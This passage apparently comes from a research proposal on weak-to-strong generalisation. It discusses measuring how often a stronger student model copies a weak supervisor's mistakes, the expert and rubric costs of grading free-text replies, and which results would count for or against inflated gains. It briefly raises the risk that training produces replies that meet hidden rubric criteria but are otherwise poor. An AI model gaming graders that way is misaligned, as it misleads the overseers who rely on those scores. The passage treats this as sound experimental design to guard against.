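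Raw agreement with the supervisor's mistakes isn't comparable across formats, because a student that guesses will repeat a mistake half the time on true/false questions, a quarter of the time with four options and almost never with short answers. The ceiling model can serve as a baseline, since it never saw the supervisor's answers. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 400 questions. If the student gives the same wrong answer on 240 of them and the ceiling model on 100, weak supervision accounts for about 140 copied mistakes, or 35% of the supervisor's errors.

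For written solutions, the researchers can compare final answers or check whether the student repeats a particular wrong step. Free text is harder to compare. Cui and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one weak model's output into another's, but two replies can give the same bad advice in entirely different words.

### A trusted reference for free text

The experiment should also include questions without a single right answer, such as what a tenant should do when a landlord keeps the deposit. In the true/false format, the student would label a given reply as sound or unsound, and in the open format it would write the reply. Scoring the written replies requires a judge that researchers trust more than the weak supervisor. EleutherAI makes the same point about weak-to-strong training in general, arguing that researchers need a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision to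 confirm that a model has generalised well.

Suppose the experiment has 100 such questions and 10 trained models, which gives 1,000 replies. The hours below are rough assumptions.

| Reference | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Four experts read every reply for 30 minutes | 2,000 expert hours | Flaws that experts overlook |
| Experts write a hidden rubric for each question in two hours | 200 expert hours, plus grading | Anything the experts did not foresee |
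| Questions whose answers become known later | Few expert hours, but months of waiting | Whether the reasoning was good |

Several experts have to read each reply, because single ratings are noisy. In *Less Data Approximates More* (2026), four experts scored written reasoning on two criteria. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.59 and 0.51, partly because they gave the top score so often that they would have agreed on many replies by chance. The average of the four scores had a reliability of 0.89, which implies about 0.67 for one expert.

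Even with good ratings, researchers still have to decide how to score a model against them. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) collects human ratings of critiques of philosophical and similar positions. Its creators multiply a critique's strength by its centrality, because raters can divide the credit between the two in different ways, but they say they are not yet sure which measure of performance is best. Some early raters could also see where a critique came from. A comparison between weak and strong models would have to hide the source from raters.

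A rubric takes much less expert time, because experts write it once and a language model or a layperson can apply it to every reply. For the tenant, it might ask whether the reply suggests requesting an itemised list in writing. The supervisor and the student must not see the rubric, or training could produce replies that meet the criteria but are otherwise poor. Grading by rubric may also miss a confident reference to a law that doesn't exist, because the experts didn't expect one when they wrote the criteria. Having the four experts read 100 of the replies would add 200 hours and show how often this happens.

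Rubric scores should stay on their original scale. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), models answered the same questions about audio recordings both as multiple choice and in free text. About 39% of the free-text answers scored between 0.2 and 0.8 on a 0-to-1 rubric. A pass mark of 0.5 would have turned many small differences in score into passes and failures.

Waiting for the answer works better for forecasts and research questions than for advice. A model could write an analysis of whether a drug trial will succeed, and researchers could compare it with the result months later. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but researchers can use it to check only the conclusion. A forecast that correctly gives the trial an 80% chance of success will seem wrong one time in five, so the experiment needs many questions. The training data for newer models may also include the results, so researchers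 would need new questions each time they changed the models.

### Which results would count for and against

The experiment that derives all the supervision from the same weak solutions would make a strong case for inflated gains if moving from true/false answers to written solutions reduced the students' chance-corrected gains, reduced their gains on individual steps, and led them to copy a larger share of the supervisor's mistakes. These results would have to hold for several pairs of models.

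Roughly equal gains in all four formats would count against the claim, provided the gaps were large enough to measure the gains. It would also count against the claim if a student trained only on true/false labels then wrote better solutions than its supervisor, by a wider margin than before training. That would mean narrow supervision had drawn out an ability to produce work as well as to recognise it.

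Mixed results would help to locate the cause.

| Where the gains fall | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Between true/false and short answers | The number of possible answers |
| Between short answers and written solutions | Length, or copying the supervisor's steps |
| Only when the student learns from demonstrations | The kind of supervision, not the answer format |
| Only when the weak model answers afresh in each format | The supervisor's accuracy in that format |
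| Only in free text | The lack of a checkable answer, or unreliable grading |

To separate the two causes in the last row, the researchers could grade the mathematics solutions with a rubric as well as by their final answers. If the final answers show gains that the rubric scores don't, the grading is at least partly at fault.
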